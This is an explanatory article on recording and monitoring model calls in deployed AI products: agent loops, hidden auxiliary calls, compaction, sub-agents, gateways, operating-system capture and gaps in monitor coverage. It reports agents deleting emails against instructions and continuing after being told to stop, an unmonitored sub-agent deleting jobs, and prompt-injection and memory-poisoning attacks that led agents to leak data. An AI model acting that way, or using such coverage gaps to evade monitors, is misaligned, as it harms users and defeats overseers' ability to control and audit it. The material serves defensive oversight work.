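# Recording and monitoring every model call in deployed AI systems

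## Model calls, records and monitors in a deployed AI product

A model call is one request to an AI model and its response. Chat assistants, coding agents and other products built on large language models make these calls whenever they need text or a decision about what to do next. Companies that run these products keep records of the calls to find faults, track costs and investigate security problems. Some also run monitors, which are models or sets of rules that check the recorded calls and flag those that need attention.

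An AI product may make one model call or several hundred between a user's question and its answer, and the conversation on the screen doesn't reliably show how many. A log designed around the conversation may hold only the question and the answer, and a monitor can't examine a call that nobody recorded. Coverage is the share of calls that reach the record or the monitor.

### From one request to many calls

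A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so the code around it, called the harness or sometimes the scaffolding, does that. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work, as a loop that takes the user's input and uses the model to generate either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is output in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a command line or a search engine, and the arguments to give it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a reply with no tool call.

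ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a one-sentence request to fix a bug in a login module. The agent might read several files, run the tests to see what fails, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a style error and run the tests once more before it commits the change. If the agent reads three files and calls one tool at a time, it makes eight tool calls before the commit, and the result of each goes back to the model in a new model call.

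According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the prompt gets longer as the conversation grows. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the hundredth call carries about 100,000 tokens of input, and the hundred calls together carry about five million, some fifty times the amount of distinct text. A model also has a context window, which limits how many tokens it can handle in one call, so the harness has to shorten the history on long tasks. One way is compaction, which uses an additional model call to write a summary that replaces the older part of the conversation.

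Compaction is an auxiliary call, one that supports the product without appearing in the conversation. Other auxiliary calls choose which model will answer, write a title for the chat or check a message for unsafe content. An agent may also start a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own loop, to do part of the task. The calls behind one request therefore tend to form a tree, and the user sees only a small part of it.

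### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Software engineers could record this kind of branching work long before language models. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for instrumenting software, defines the usual terms. A log is a timestamped message from a component, such as a message that a model call finished at a certain second. Logs are widely used, but they usually lack context such as where in the program the call came from. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as calls per minute or tokens per day.

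A span is the record of a single operation, with a name, timings and a set of attributes. A trace joins all the spans that belong to one request. Its root span covers the whole request, and the spans for later operations are nested beneath it as children. In the bug-fix example, each model call and each test run would have its own span beneath the root span.

Engineers writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) advise using metrics for alerts and traces for debugging. They also warn against putting session identifiers into metrics, because thousands of unique values a day can crash the metrics server. A metric can therefore show that a product made 8,000 calls yesterday, but engineers can't use it to identify the individual calls.

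*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection in agents, reports that the trace of a typical run contains tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in one representative run of a database assistant. These spans cover tool calls, memory operations, safety checks and messages between agents as well as model calls, so the number of spans in a trace does not show how many model calls were made.

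Not every span contains the text of the call. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a scheme in which the span for a model call holds the provider, the model name and a request identifier. It can also include a preview of the input and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Anyone who still has the original text can check it against the hash, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. Such a span is good evidence that a call took place but provides very little evidence of what the call contained.

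A trace shows only the steps that programmers have written code to record as spans. If they leave out that code for a step, the trace has fewer branches but still looks complete.

### Made, recorded, retained, reviewed

A call can drop out of sight at several points, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Stage | What has happened | How calls fail to get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Made | The product sent a request and a model responded | Every call is here; this is the full population |
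| Recorded | Some component wrote the call down, with or without its text | The code emits no record, or the record is lost on its way to storage |
| Retained | The record still exists when someone wants it | Sampling discards it, or a deletion date passes |
| Reviewed | A monitor or a person has examined it | The monitor takes only a sample, or only certain kinds of traffic |

Losses at the second stage can be deliberate. The CNCF engineers recommend sending traces in the background so that a tool never waits for the tracing system. If that system is unreachable, the product keeps running and the telemetry is lost. This is sensible for a business, but it means that a product can work normally while its records are incomplete.

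Coverage at any stage is the share of all calls made that reach it. If each stage draws only on the one before, coverage is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. For example, if a product records 90% of its calls, retains 10% of those records and has a monitor read half of what it retained, the monitor reads 4.5% of all calls (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5). The company could still truthfully announce that its monitor reads 50% of retained traffic. The multiplication doesn't apply to a live monitor, which can examine calls that are never stored. Stating every figure as a share of calls made avoids the problem.

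The unit used to measure log coverage matters as much as the denominator. A product might handle 1,000 requests in a day. Nine hundred are simple questions that take three calls each, at 1,000 tokens a call, and the other hundred are agent tasks that take 60 calls each, at 20,000 tokens a call. If the log keeps only the call that wrote each visible reply, it covers 100% of requests, 11.5% of the 8,700 calls and about 2.4% of tokens.

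Published figures don't use these units consistently. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a document from the maker of the Claude models, reports that roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's internal agent harnesses reach one of its monitors at some point. That figure covers tokens in one kind of traffic and doesn't give the share of calls or tasks monitored. The same account mentions a second monitor that reads only the model's output and not the prompt, so a call counted as "reviewed" may have been only partly read.

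There may be no single right unit of observation. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that the unit for agents is still undefined, because one model call is too small to show what an agent was doing and a whole run takes a lot of resources to keep and examine. For measuring coverage, it is safest to count calls, since a run can appear in the log even when most of its calls are missing.

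### What an investigator needs to find in the record

An investigator will first want the model's full input. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They rate the context, meaning every token available to the model, as even more relevant than the run's message histories and execution logs. Manipulated context may exist only briefly and leave no trace, so they want the full context kept in tamper-proof storage.

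The 2025 EchoLeak vulnerability shows why recording only the user's message is not enough. An email with hidden instructions led Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal private data without any action by the user. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the public advisories omit the details needed to explain how and why the agent complied. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and the model's reasoning.

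The record also covers the model's output, including the visible reply, any tool calls and the reasoning text that many models generate before they answer. When a product uses several models, Ezell and colleagues want the inputs and outputs of every model and harness component. If one model writes a response and another approves it, either could be the source of a failure.

A model's output is only a request until the harness acts on it, so what happened next has to be recorded separately. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the tools an agent could have used from those it did use, and ask for the exact arguments, the responses and any action on the operating system. A status code is little help because the standard success code means only that the server handled the request, and the agent may still have deleted the wrong file.

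The record also has to show which call led to which, because a fault may appear many steps after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of a stale memory entry at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. Timestamps alone aren't enough to connect the two, particularly when several agents run at once. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that each write their own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to the next has to join the logs first.

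A correct account of what caused an outcome doesn't show whether evidence supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. For example, a false memory entry can cause an agent to act without being valid evidence for the action.

Finally, the investigator has to know the exact model version, the agent and process that sent the request, and the person or agent that delegated the task. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the investigator needs to know whether the agent was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity. Without that information, an investigator cannot tell whether permissions were set badly or the agent got around them.

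### Missing a call and misjudging one

A harmful call can go unnoticed because no monitor examined it, which wider recording can help prevent but a better monitor can't. It can also go unnoticed because a monitor examined it and let it pass, in which case the monitor needs improving and wider recording won't help.

If harmful calls are as common in the reviewed traffic as elsewhere, the chance of catching one is roughly coverage multiplied by the monitor's detection rate. A monitor that reads 20% of traffic and flags 95% of the harmful calls it reads catches 19% of all harmful calls. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase that to 20%, while doubling coverage would increase it to 38%. The assumption is generous, because unrecorded traffic often comes from new tools and unusual set-ups, and there is no particular reason to expect those to be the safest.

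Companies have tended to test how well a monitor judges the transcripts it receives. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of harmful things a misaligned agent might do, and check whether their monitors flag them. These tests don't measure coverage, the share of real calls that reach the monitor, because the transcripts are given to the monitor directly. GovAI asks companies to publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, separately from the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer.

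If monitoring fails but the records of model calls are kept, the calls can still be checked later. For eleven months up to April 2026, 133 million chats from Anthropic's data-labelling contractors ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of what they would have flagged. But Anthropic had retained transcripts, so when it discovered the gap, it ran a classifier over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

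In the other episode, according to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no record. A late review repaired most of the damage in the contractor case, but nothing comparable was possible here.

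### The case for recording less

Many engineers would say that recording and monitoring every call is excessive. Most auxiliary calls are trivial, and nobody will ever investigate the one that titled a chat about soup recipes. Storing every call costs money, and reading them all costs more. The CNCF engineers use automated checks to pick out anomalous sessions, and humans don't read the rest because no team can go through hundreds of sessions a day.

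Privacy is the more serious objection. A complete log of model inputs includes people's emails, medical questions and passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues want extensive records, but accept that these are in tension with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, and that nobody has yet studied the trade-off in depth. Ezell and colleagues also want retention periods to consider storage costs and privacy.

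These objections are strong against keeping the full text of everything forever, but weaker against recording that each call took place. A span with a time, a model name, a parent and a token count is small and, with some care over identifiers, reveals little about the user, yet it shows that a call happened and where it belongs. However, nobody can tell in advance which calls are trivial. A seemingly routine compaction summary might leave out the user's instruction not to touch a certain folder, and every later call would work from that summary. If the log kept only a hash of the summary, an investigator could see that it was made but not what it left out.

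## The calls users do not see

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, labels the cost of its model calls as "main", "subagent" or "auxiliary". Anthropic documents these labels so customers can see where their tokens go. Claude Code's event records also include a more specific label for the part of the program that sent the request, such as "compact" for a compaction.

### One request, nine calls

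Suppose a user opens a new chat with an assistant that can look up web pages and operate a company's servers. The user pastes in a very long server log and asks whether a software flaw described on a certain web page caused the errors. The message ends with an instruction not to restart anything without confirmation. The product might then make these calls:

| | Call | What goes in | What comes out | In the chat log? |
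|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router | The user's message | A choice of model | No |
| 2 | Safety classifier | The user's message | A verdict, "allowed" | No |
| 3 | Main model | The message and the pasted log | "I'll look into it", plus two tool calls | Yes |
| 4 | Page summary | The web page and a question about it | A short answer | No |
| 5 | Sub-agent, first call | A task description | A request to search the server's files | No |
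| 6 | Sub-agent, second call | The task and the search results | A report | No |
| 7 | Compaction | The whole history so far | A summary that replaces it | No |
| 8 | Main model | The summary | The final answer | Yes |
| 9 | Title | The user's message and the answer | A few words for the sidebar | No |

The chat log contains two of the nine calls, and both are incomplete. It includes the answer from call 8, but the input to that call was the summary from call 7, not the conversation the user sees. If the assistant later restarted a server, an investigator would find the user's instruction in the chat log and might wrongly assume that the model had received it.

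### Choosing a model, a query and a verdict

A router reads the user's message, sometimes with recent history, and returns the name of a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a router in ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. A router can be a language model, a much smaller classifier or a few lines of ordinary code, but only the first two involve a model call. The router's output is a setting rather than a message, so it has no natural place in a conversation log, but without it nobody can be sure which model wrote the reply.

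Products that search documents or the web often use a model to write the search query. If a user has been asking about a medicine and then types "and for children?", that message alone won't work as a query because it doesn't name the medicine. Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface, sends recent messages to a model with a prompt that asks for search queries, and the model returns a short list. Administrators can assign such tasks to a separate "task model", typically a small one. Otherwise the chat's own model does them. If the query left out "children", the main model would answer from the wrong documents, but its own input and output would look normal.

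Safety classifiers read a message or a proposed action and return a verdict. Claude Code sessions in the terminal start in auto mode by default. According to Anthropic, a classifier reviews most web fetches in this mode, and the user gets no prompt. The user notices the classifier only when it blocks something. The approvals matter more for an investigation, since the classifier let through any harmful action that went ahead.

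A classifier can affect a task even when it fails to return a result. Anthropic explains that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, denies a tool call if the request to the classifier fails. An agent that suddenly can't do what it did an hour ago may therefore be affected by an overloaded classifier. AI companies also run classifiers on their own servers, where a product's developer can't record them.

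### Reading on the main model's behalf

When Claude Code looks something up on a web page, the main model usually doesn't see the page. It supplies an address and a question, and a separate model call reads the page and returns an answer. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes the steps as of October 2025. The harness checked the address against a list of blocked domains, downloaded the page, converted it to simply formatted text and trimmed it if it was long. It then put the text in a prompt for Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, and passed Haiku's answer to the main model.

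The main model therefore never receives anything that the question didn't cover or that the harness trimmed. For instance, the page in the example might mention near the end that the flaw affects only old versions of the software. If the main model's question covered only the errors the flaw causes, its answer could blame the flaw, without any caveat, for errors on a server that never had it. Claude Code users can press a key to display the question and the answer, so this call is less hidden than most, but the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

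In recent versions, the many users who sign in with a claude.ai account have a built-in sub-agent for web pages. The main model starts the sub-agent, which calls the fetch tool, reads the page and reports back. That takes at least two model calls, one to request the page and one to answer. The nine-call example would therefore become ten after a software update that the user might not notice.

By default, the web sub-agent runs on whichever model the name "haiku" points to. According to Anthropic's model documentation, this is Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Haiku 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. Customers can point the name at another model with a setting that Anthropic says also controls background functions.

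Sub-agents receive a task description, sometimes with part of the parent's context. Anthropic recommends them for running tests and processing log files, because the bulky output stays with the sub-agent and only a summary returns to the main conversation. The feature is therefore meant to keep these calls out of the conversation. Anthropic says Claude Code's sub-agents have also run in the background by default since version 2.1.198.

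A sub-agent can break a restriction it was never given. In the example, the main model has to copy "don't restart anything" into the task description. If it writes only "find the cause of these errors and fix it", the sub-agent might reasonably restart the server, and its two calls would show it following its instructions. An investigator would need call 3, in which the main model wrote the task description, to see that the restriction was left out.

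Some usage figures leave sub-agents out as well. In the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the "usage" field counts only the main loop, and Anthropic warns that it undercounts once an agent starts sub-agents. A separate field covers the main loop and all its sub-agents. If the program crashes before reporting any totals, developers can recover the main loop's input tokens from the messages they received, but not the sub-agents' tokens.

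### Compaction and the deleted inbox

The agent's own model often writes the compaction summary. That call can be one of the largest in a session because its input includes everything being condensed. The user sees at most a notice that compaction took place, and even the developer may be unable to read the result. According to OpenAI's account of the Codex agent loop, the company's compaction service returns an encrypted item instead of ordinary text.

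In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lost a large number of emails to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Yue had told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. In a quotation on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explains that this had worked well on a toy inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. A screenshot shows Yue objecting at 6:01 pm, 6:02 and 6:03, the last time with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent went on clearing old mail.

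OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically after attempts to stop it remotely failed.

These accounts don't include the summary that the compaction produced, so the explanation is plausible but rests on Yue's word. The loss of an earlier instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after it was told to stop, because those orders came after the compaction. The harness may have held back new messages until the agent finished its turn, which would be a separate fault.

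In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to test whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent tools for listing, reading and deleting emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that didn't authorise any deletion.

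In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30, so a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is in its context. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the follow-up message, so they are less varied than the total suggests.

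The researchers then planted instructions in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks, and tested how many survived different methods of compaction. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. The results varied widely with the set-up, and even GPT-5.4-mini, the best compactor they tested, kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. In tool-using sessions of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%, but it fell as the sessions got longer. Instructions were more likely to survive if they came near the end of the conversation or if the user had marked them as important.

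This test was hard because the instruction usually sat at the top and each long chat joined more than a hundred separate conversations. But compaction also lost most of the 126 real instructions that Wang and colleagues took from GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

The remedy adds more hidden calls. A small model reads each user message and extracts any standing instruction, and the harness attaches the list to the summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. One of the datasets averages 257 user messages per conversation, which would mean about 257 additional calls to record.

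Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point to an alternative to summarising that needs no model call. The harness replaces old tool results with placeholders, which removes some information from the context but leaves the user's words unchanged. In an earlier study that they cite, agents using this method solved as many software problems as agents using summaries, at lower cost.

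Shah and Kathrotia also want the harness to record which instructions went into each compaction and which came out, because standard spans contain neither. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults of several kinds. Checks based on standard spans caught 23.3% of the faulty runs, while checks based on their fuller records caught 98.3%. They built the faults and the record format around the same theory of what goes wrong, so the 98.3% figure probably overstates the benefit of the fuller records. The 23.3% figure suggests that a trace can include a span for a compaction and still give little help in finding what was lost.

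OpenClaw also has a notes file that survives compaction. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent edited this file itself after the deletions. A rule in this file would be safer than one in the chat, as long as it is added before compaction.

### Memory written for later sessions

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. A memory call takes a stretch of conversation and returns a few sentences to store. Later calls may merge old notes, a step known as consolidation. In some products the main model writes the note as an ordinary tool call, while others use a separate call after the session ends. By then no conversation is open for the call to appear in, and its effects show up in a different one, perhaps weeks later.

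Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks exploited this in October 2025. They had an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service read a web page whose text imitated the format of the agent's own summarising prompt. The model that summarised the session treated the attacker's text as part of its task instead of as content to condense, and wrote the instructions into memory. In a later session the agent followed them and sent the user's conversation data to the attacker. Shah and Kathrotia cite a similar attack in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the hidden instructions and acted on them on other websites.

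Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia describe "authority collapse", in which consolidation keeps a claim but drops the information about who made it and how far to rely on it. Suppose a supplier emails that its invoices don't need approval. If the stored note reads "this supplier's invoices don't need approval", the supplier's claim now looks like company policy. In research they cite, authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with its source's authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

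### Retries and fallbacks

When a request times out or the server is overloaded, the harness normally resends the same or nearly the same input, usually to the same model, and the user sees only a delay. Claude Code's trace groups all the attempts into one span, with a count and a small entry for each, so counting spans undercounts requests. A request that timed out may still have run on the provider's servers and produced text that nobody received.

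When a Claude model refuses a request, Anthropic's servers can fall back to another model before the user sees anything. Claude Code records the refusal with a marker for the fallback, and if the second model also refuses, one turn produces two refusal records. An error log includes neither, because a refusal arrives as a technically successful response. A security team would probably want to see a request that one model refused and another answered, but the conversation contains only the answer.

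### Completions that a tool server requests

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI products to outside tools, which run on their own servers. Normally the harness sends a request to a tool server and gets a result. Under MCP, a tool server can also request a model call from the harness. The protocol's term for this is "sampling", which is unrelated to keeping a sample of traces.

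A tool server that has to summarise a code file, for example, can send the harness a list of messages and a length limit, along with an optional system prompt and preferences about the model's cost, speed and ability. The harness chooses the model, often the one the user is already talking to, and makes the call on the user's account. It then sends the text back to the server, which uses it to finish the job and returns a tool result. Since November 2025 the protocol has also let the server offer tools to the model in its request, so one request can lead to a loop of model and tool calls.

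The conversation log contains at most the tool result. The prompt came from the server and the completion went back to it, so neither was part of the conversation. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that products let a person review and reject these requests.

When a server requests a model call, its operator writes the prompt and the user pays for the answer. In December 2025 Palo Alto Networks demonstrated how a server could abuse this, using a tool that summarised code. The tool's server added an instruction to write a short story too. The model wrote the story at the user's expense, but the coding assistant displayed only the summary. The story did no harm beyond its cost, but a malicious server could request something worse in the same way. Any record of such a call needs to include which server requested it.

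### How much of the traffic is auxiliary

Few figures are published, and most are about cost. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's background work, such as summarising earlier conversations so that users can resume them, typically costs under $0.04 per session. Business customers spend an average of around $13 on Claude Code per developer per active day. If a developer ran ten sessions in a day, background work would cost up to about $0.40, or 3% of that average. Its share of calls could be much higher, because small models are cheap to run. The estimate also leaves out most of the sub-agents' work, which can be substantial. Anthropic estimates that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the team members plan their work before making changes.

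On DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, a Claude Code user reported that 36% of their API calls went to Haiku rather than the model they had chosen. This is weak evidence because it describes one person's work, the article doesn't clearly distinguish sub-agent calls from other calls, and much of the Haiku traffic was sub-agents exploring code. Companies that turn on Claude Code's metrics can get a better figure for their own use, because the token counts are labeled as main, sub-agent or auxiliary traffic.

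### Which hidden calls carry little risk

Generating titles is the clearest example of a model call that users do not see. OpenClaw has a "utility model" that writes session titles, names for Telegram and Discord threads, and short progress messages. By default it is a small model from the same provider as the main one, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. To generate a title, the model takes the conversation as input and returns a few words, which OpenClaw displays as a label on the chat rather than as a message in it. If a separate utility model fails to produce a title, OpenClaw tries once more with the main model, so one title can take two calls.

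A pasted document with hidden instructions could produce a strange title. That is normally the only damage, because the call that writes the title has no tools and no other model acts on the result. The same was true of the small creative messages that Haiku once wrote while Claude Code users typed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* listed their cost as about one cent a day, but the current version no longer mentions them.

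The risk depends mainly on where the output goes. A progress message carries slightly more risk than a title, because a user who reads "sorting your emails" is unlikely to rush to stop an agent that is deleting them. A summary of an old session does little harm in a list of past chats. But Claude Code also lets some users resume a large session from a summary, and that summary can lose instructions, as a compaction can.

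Even a call that only generates a chat title may carry sensitive text. If an OpenClaw user picks a utility model from a different company, that company receives text from the chat to generate the title.

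## Where a call can be recorded

A model call can be recorded in four places: the application that makes it, a gateway between the application and the provider, the operating system of the machine where the application runs, and the servers that run the model. The company that deploys an agent can usually record calls in all of these places except the provider's servers. The same call leaves a different record in each place, and recording in any one place misses some calls that could be recorded in another.

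### Inside the application

Recording inside the application takes extra code, called instrumentation, that writes a record when the harness makes a call. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that adds this code while the agent runs, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent.

AgentTrace replaces each public method of the agent (a named piece of code that other code can run) with a wrapper. When the harness runs the method, the wrapper writes a start event with a summary of the inputs. It then runs the original code and writes a second event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the model's response contains reasoning text between recognisable markers, the wrapper stores that text as a separate event. AgentTrace can also patch common libraries for web requests, databases and caches so that each use produces a span.

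The application is the best place to record why a call happened, because the harness has the task, the current step and the tool result that led to the call. But it is easy to miss calls there. If a private helper method calls a model through a library that the logging package AgentTrace doesn't patch, the log will contain no event for that call. AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low, but they publish no measurements of it or of the share of calls that the package records.

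Many agents come with instrumentation that is off or incomplete by default. In Anthropic's Claude Code, tracing is off until someone enables it, and the spans then omit prompt text and tool-use details unless further settings include them. The model's output appears on spans only in a debugging mode that Anthropic advises against using in production. Recorded text is also limited to 60 KB by default, very roughly 15,000 tokens of English, so a long file or web page doesn't fit.

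Claude Code's traces include calls made by its built-in sub-agents. But Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to the programs it launches, so the traces omit model calls made by a script the agent runs, unless someone configures that script separately. Settings files on employees' computers don't apply to sessions that run in the cloud. Some companies use a script to generate the login details for their log server, and if that script fails, the server receives nothing from the session until the script works again.

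OpenAI's Codex has different gaps. According to Comet's *Observability for OpenAI Codex with Opik*, the traces it exports contain spans for internal steps such as authentication, but no span for each model call and no prompt or response text. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, Codex sent no telemetry when it ran as a tool server for another agent.

Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes fuller traces for the company's own agent. These include spans for model calls, hand-offs to sub-agents and fallbacks to another provider, but users have to turn the traces on. Claude add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook can send complete prompts and tool results to a server the customer runs, according to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*.

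Some auxiliary calls appear in application records only through their results. The record of each tool decision in Anthropic's Cowork includes the safety classifier's verdict, which is "unavailable" if the request to the classifier failed. An investigator can tell that the classifier approved an action, but would need the classifier's input to find out why.

### At a gateway

A company that uses a gateway gives its applications the gateway's address instead of the provider's. An application sends its request to the gateway, which records the time and the sender, adds the company's API key (the credential that identifies a paying customer) and forwards the request to the provider. When the response comes back, the gateway records the token counts and passes the response to the application. The gateway can also store the full text of the request and response because it handles both in readable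 form.

The gateway records calls from every program that uses its address, in any programming language. This includes auxiliary calls that nobody thought to instrument, such as a title-generation call in old code.

Some gateways don't record the text of a call on their own. Redpanda's *Self-Managed Agent Telemetry Reference* says the company's AI gateway can attribute spending, tokens and response times without help from the agent, but prompts, responses and tool calls appear in its transcripts only if the agent exports them. A company that relied on this gateway alone could work out when an agent made an expensive call, but not what the agent asked for.

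Gateway records also contain little about a call's purpose. A request to summarise a page can look the same as a request to title a chat, since both can ask a small model to shorten a block of text. The harness can add an identifier that links the request to the rest of the trace, but Claude Code doesn't send one through a custom gateway by default, because some gateways reject headers they don't recognise. Unless an administrator changes this setting, adding a gateway to record more calls makes each call harder to connect to its cause.

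Calls bypass the gateway when a program has its own API key and contacts the provider directly. For example, a developer may have put a personal key in a test script, or an outside tool server may use its operator's account. A firewall that lets only the gateway reach AI providers would block the script's calls but not the tool server's, because the tool server runs on someone else's network. The gateway also doesn't record calls to models that run on the same machine as the application, or any extra calls the provider makes on its own servers.

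### From the operating system

An operating system handles the network connections of every program on a machine, but most of what those programs send to AI providers is encrypted. The network traffic alone shows which server a program contacted, when, and how much data it sent. To capture the text, a recording tool has to copy it before the program encrypts it.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records model calls with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs when chosen events occur. Programs usually encrypt web traffic with a shared library for TLS, the standard encryption protocol. AgentSight attaches one probe to the library's write function to capture requests before they are encrypted, and another to its read function to capture responses after they are decrypted. Other probes record when programs start, open files or make network connections.

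AgentSight then links each model response to the actions that followed. It checks whether the process that acted descends from the agent's process, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the response mentioned the same file, address or command. A second model searches the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, an agent building a software project followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence in 521 events, which it merged into 37, and the second model identified the sequence as an attack. Zheng and colleagues don't report a detection rate over many attacks.

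They measured the overhead by running Claude Code three times on each of three tasks. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time needed to study a code repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling a project. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured AgentSight again on three similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code, and found overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Both tests were small, but in both, this kind of capture added a few per cent to the running time.

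Operating-system capture works on closed-source agents and doesn't need the agent's cooperation. It can also follow the programs an agent starts, which matters because a tool call often opens a command line that starts another program to do the work. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) warns that watching only the agent's main process misses most security-relevant operations.

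The probes work only if they are attached to the right function. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copies of the TLS library, so AgentSight has to search inside the program for the function. eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the tool's documentation, explains that this capture needs Linux and administrator rights and doesn't work for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer of Heron, a similar tool, writes in a comment on the product-launch site Product Hunt that such probes don't automatically cover programs that use Go's TLS code or rustls, a Rust library. Requests to a model on the same machine may also be unencrypted, in which case the TLS probes don't record them.

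A recording tool may also miss part of a long call. AgentLoupe, the tool that Bao and colleagues built, copies at most about 128 KiB from each piece of data that passes through the TLS library. A compaction call with 100,000 tokens of input contains roughly 400,000 characters, so the record would be incomplete unless the program sent the text in smaller pieces. AgentLoupe marks incomplete records. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense*, loses events when its memory buffer is full, but it counts the lost events, so an investigator knows that the record has gaps.

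AgentSight also loses track of work that the agent schedules for later. Bao and colleagues had an agent write a malicious script and ask the system's scheduler to run it every hour. The scheduler isn't a descendant process of the agent, so AgentSight excludes the processes that the scheduler starts. It would also miss any model call made by a scheduled script. AgentLoupe instead labels the files an agent writes, and any process that later opens one inherits the label. It traced the scheduled attack back to the original model call. Its overhead was 4.5% to 8% across three tasks. Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on only two staged attacks and haven't measured how often the labels spread to unrelated processes.

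Tools that omit the TLS probes have lower overhead but record no model calls. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and files, at an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%. Its record can show that an agent's script changed a file, but it contains no prompt that would explain the change.

### On the provider's servers

When a request reaches the provider, a server checks the API key, selects the model, generates the response and counts the tokens for the bill. The provider can record each step. Its records can include every call to its models, whether the call came through a gateway or from a forgotten script, including requests that timed out before the customer received a response. They don't include calls to other companies' models or to models on the customer's own machines.

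The provider has the text of each call and the customer's account, but often can't tell which user request the call belongs to. If a harness makes nine calls for one user request, they may arrive as nine separate items, perhaps under several keys. Claude Code reduces this problem when it connects directly to Anthropic by sending a trace identifier with each call and storing the one that comes back, which links the customer's record to the server's. It doesn't send the identifier to other providers.

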